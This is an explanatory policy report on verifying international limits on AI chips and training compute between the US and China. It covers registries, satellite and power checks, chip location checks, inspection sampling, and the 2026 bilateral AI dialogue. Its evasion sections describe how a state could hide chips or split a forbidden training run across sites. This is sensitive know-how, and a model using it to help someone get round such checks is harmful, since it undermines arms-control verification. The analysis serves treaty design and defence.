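Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits. He thinks this could work better for chips than for nuclear goods. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

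Anyone trying to cheat would have to divert chips before they reached the registry or report working chips as waste. If 70 of every 100 processor dies work and the factory reports only 60, a seventh of its output goes unrecorded. To rule this out, inspectors would need access to the production data that Chinese chipmakers have most reason to keep secret. China would want the same access to TSMC's records, and Taiwan would have to agree.

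Belfield would also use chips as a reward. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed an international agency's checks could import advanced chips. This would give China something in exchange for opening its data centres, though the offer will be worth less as Huawei's chips improve. The leader would also give up part of its lead, but it would have a better idea of how large the remaining lead was.

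#### Buildings and electricity

Each side can already use satellite images to check the other's big sites without permission. But chip counts based on these images are imprecise, as Cottier and Bye's wide range for Huawei's Horinger site shows.

Electricity use provides another check. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is roughly what 80,000 households use. Anyone cheating would have to hide the cooling, power lines and electricity bills, or put the chips beside something that already uses a lot of power.

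Satellites can help enforce a limit near the frontier, but hardly one as low as MIRI's ceiling, which is 500 times lower. The 300 H100s for a run at that ceiling would fit in an ordinary office building. Including their servers and cooling, they need roughly 0.4 megawatts, about as much as 340 households.

#### The location of a chip

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message from a server in a known place. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act would require some way of tracking exported American chips.

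This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone to Beijing, but not whether a shop or the army was using it. A cheat could keep the chip offline, but would then have to explain why it wasn't responding. A cheat could also try to steal the key and respond from somewhere else. Older chips would need new firmware (built-in software), which their owners could decline to install.

#### Inspection on site

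Inspectors inside a building can count chips, read serial numbers and look for tampering. Belfield points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out rigorous inspections in the chemical industry, another industry with both civilian and military uses. MIRI's draft also relies on challenge inspections, in which one side asks to see a site it finds suspicious. A side that was cheating would have to remove the chips before the visit or refuse entry, which would give the other side more reason for suspicion.

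#### What the chips were used for

Counting chips doesn't show whether a training run is permitted or forbidden. Much of the work on this problem goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, and the developer keeps enough information to show how each run produced it. Inspectors can then take a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the records on them. Shavit also wanted to monitor the chip supply chain, because the scheme fails if a developer can train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

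Belfield credits Shavit with another idea for remote checks. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the customer's data. A late answer is therefore a reason to look further, since the chip may be doing something innocent.

How many chips would inspectors have to sample? If a share f of the declared chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine n chips at random, then

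chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

There are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, according to ChinaTalk's figures. A training run as large as Grok 4's would occupy about 146,000 H100s, or 8% of that stock, for 100 days. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching it after checking about 36 chips at random. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to check nearly 19,000 to have the same chance. These sample sizes assume that the records on the chips are genuine and that the forbidden run used declared chips, but they still show that a strict ceiling is much harder to enforce than a loose one.

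#### What is ready

| Check | What a cheat would have to hide | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Diverted chips and false figures for waste | Ordinary auditing, but no shared registry and no access to factories |
| Satellite and power data | Buildings, cooling and electricity use | Works now for large sites, with wide margins of error |
| Location checks | Chips that have left their declared region | Simple in principle; harder for chips already sold |
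| Site inspection | Chips moved before a visit | Could begin soon after both sides agreed on access |
| Checks on use | Forbidden runs, false records and altered chips | Needs years of development to work without inspectors present |

Scher and colleagues describe remote checks on chips as early-stage work. They want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to replace some of the inspections later. Kryś and colleagues likewise call current work on detecting split-up training runs preliminary. The two governments could therefore start checking compliance with a cap on large data centres fairly quickly if both were willing, but a cap on what developers do inside them would require on-site inspectors for some time.

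### Ways around the checks

#### Training spread over many sites

A developer can split training across several sites by giving each one a copy of the model and a share of the data, training the copies separately and periodically combining the results. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training when one organisation coordinates it, and decentralised training when many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5.

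The copies used to need very fast connections because they had to combine their results often. Newer methods cut this traffic by up to a factor of 500, which could allow training over ordinary internet connections. Contributors on different continents trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way, synchronising their copies only once every 38 minutes. So far, models trained like this have about 10 billion parameters and do worse on tests than other models of their size.

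A developer could use the same methods to split one forbidden run into several jobs that each look legal. MIRI's exemption for small groups of chips is vulnerable to this. One group of 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 19 such groups working together would take less than 100 days and cost about $9.5 million. The run would still break the treaty, but no inspector would be at any of the sites.

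The US limit on rented compute has a similar weakness. Ten sites, each just under 12 million TPP, could together supply about 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, somewhat more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. BIS counts linked sites together, but it would have to discover the links. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies might notice them by comparing how much data customers send and to which addresses. Competitors would have to share information to do this, and a customer could delay or disguise the traffic.

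This evasion works against limits on single sites and single runs, but not against a cap on the total stock, because a country has the same number of chips wherever it puts them. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need.

#### Reinforcement learning and inference

Unlike a cap on chips, a ceiling on training FLOP doesn't limit inference, which is the running of a finished model. Developers can also improve a model's performance by running it for longer on each problem, so a rival that had reached the ceiling could use its spare chips for that. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on very large training runs.

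Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, is harder for an inspector to classify. SB 53 counts it towards the 10²⁶ FLOP, but the model spends much of this training attempting practice problems, and on the chip that looks a lot like answering customers. The first step in MIRI's monitoring would be to determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, a distinction that reinforcement learning blurs. Kryś and colleagues add that this later stage of training is particularly easy to spread over many sites.

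#### Chips that already exist

New chips quickly outnumber old ones as long as world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. If a rival growing at that rate hid 10% of its stock today and declared everything it added later, the hidden chips would make up less than 2% of its total after two years. Even so, inspectors may need to follow more than new production.

Scher and colleagues disagree, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for compute smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for about a thousand training runs at MIRI's ceiling in 100 days. A frozen ratio does depend on the share, so the error would shrink as more chips were made. If an agreement stopped chip production, the error would not shrink this way, since hidden chips would keep their share until they wore out.

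Smuggled chips also raise a legal problem, because owners who declared them would be admitting to a crime. An honest declaration might therefore require an amnesty, but American officials would dislike forgiving people who had evaded their export controls. Without an amnesty, the chips most likely to be missing from China's count would be those that American investigators had already failed to find.

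#### Secrets in civilian data centres

Most AI chips belong to companies, which have good reasons to keep outsiders away from the customer data, unreleased models and training methods in their data centres. MIRI's draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. Belfield proposes giving auditors anonymised reports of how much the chips are used, not what they are used for. That protects more secrets but makes it harder for inspectors to tell what kind of work the chips are doing.

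A full declaration would reveal where a country keeps its most valuable computers. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states might sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, each side would be giving the other a list of targets. Governments could reduce the risk by withholding a site's exact address until inspectors chose to visit it. But a government that feared an attack might still prefer no agreement to one that listed its data centres.

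### If a tenth of the rival's chips are undeclared

Suppose China has 1.82 million H100-equivalents inside its borders and leaves 10% of them, or 182,000, out of its declaration. The United States has 14.4 million, correctly counted. Here is what happens under different limits:

| Agreed limit | What the declaration shows | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen ratio | American lead of 8.8 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 |
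| Growth of at most 50% a year | 50% | 65%, if the hidden stock triples in a year |
| Equal cap of 14.4 million, after China has filled it and still hides a tenth | Parity | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |
| Training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | No violation | Enough hidden chips for a run of about 6×10²⁶ FLOP |

The training ceiling is the first limit to fail. In 100 days, the hidden tenth of the chip stock could complete a larger training run than Grok 4's, exceeding the ceiling by a factor of about 600. Breaking the ceiling would take only 300 H100s, or about one in every 6,000 chips in the stock.

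Hiding all 182,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be difficult. They would need roughly 255 megawatts, as much power as 200,000 households use, and analysts have already found a site with fewer than half as many. Spread over 20 sites, they would need about 13 megawatts at each, which is much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. Methods that let distant sites train a model together would help a cheat most in this case.

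An equal cap tolerates error better, but a 10% error is enough to change who is ahead. The growth limit on new production still works unless the rival also has a hidden factory, because without one its stock of undeclared chips doesn't grow. The frozen ratio tolerates the error best. The gap between 8.8 to 1 and 7.9 to 1 is smaller than the uncertainty that smuggling alone causes, so a leader that can accept today's estimates could also accept this much cheating.

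A higher training limit would also be harder to cheat on. With a limit of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater would need most of the 182,000 chips for a single violation. But both sides could then legally train models as large as Grok 4, which is far beyond what MIRI considers safe.

### The US-China dialogue

The US and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but the published agenda does not include limits on compute. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

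Days later, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The next round of talks took place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Bessent planned to talk to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, about safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for emergencies. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that American officials considered export controls non-negotiable. The administration issued its rule on remote access to chips hours before Trump and Bessent left for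 Asia. Daniel Remler of CNAS expected Chinese officials to bring up the controls anyway, because he sees them as the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

After the summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the military agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Counting chips would not help verify the agreement, because it concerns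 how AI is used.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire suspects September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He told a panel that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If so, China has little reason to accept a frozen ratio now, and the United States has little reason to offer an equal cap.

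The incident channel could still establish some of the procedures and staff that a compute agreement would need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff. MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty in stages also starts with transparency and building confidence. Officials who had learned to exchange incident reports might later exchange figures on their largest data centres, and satellites could partly check those figures without on-site inspections.
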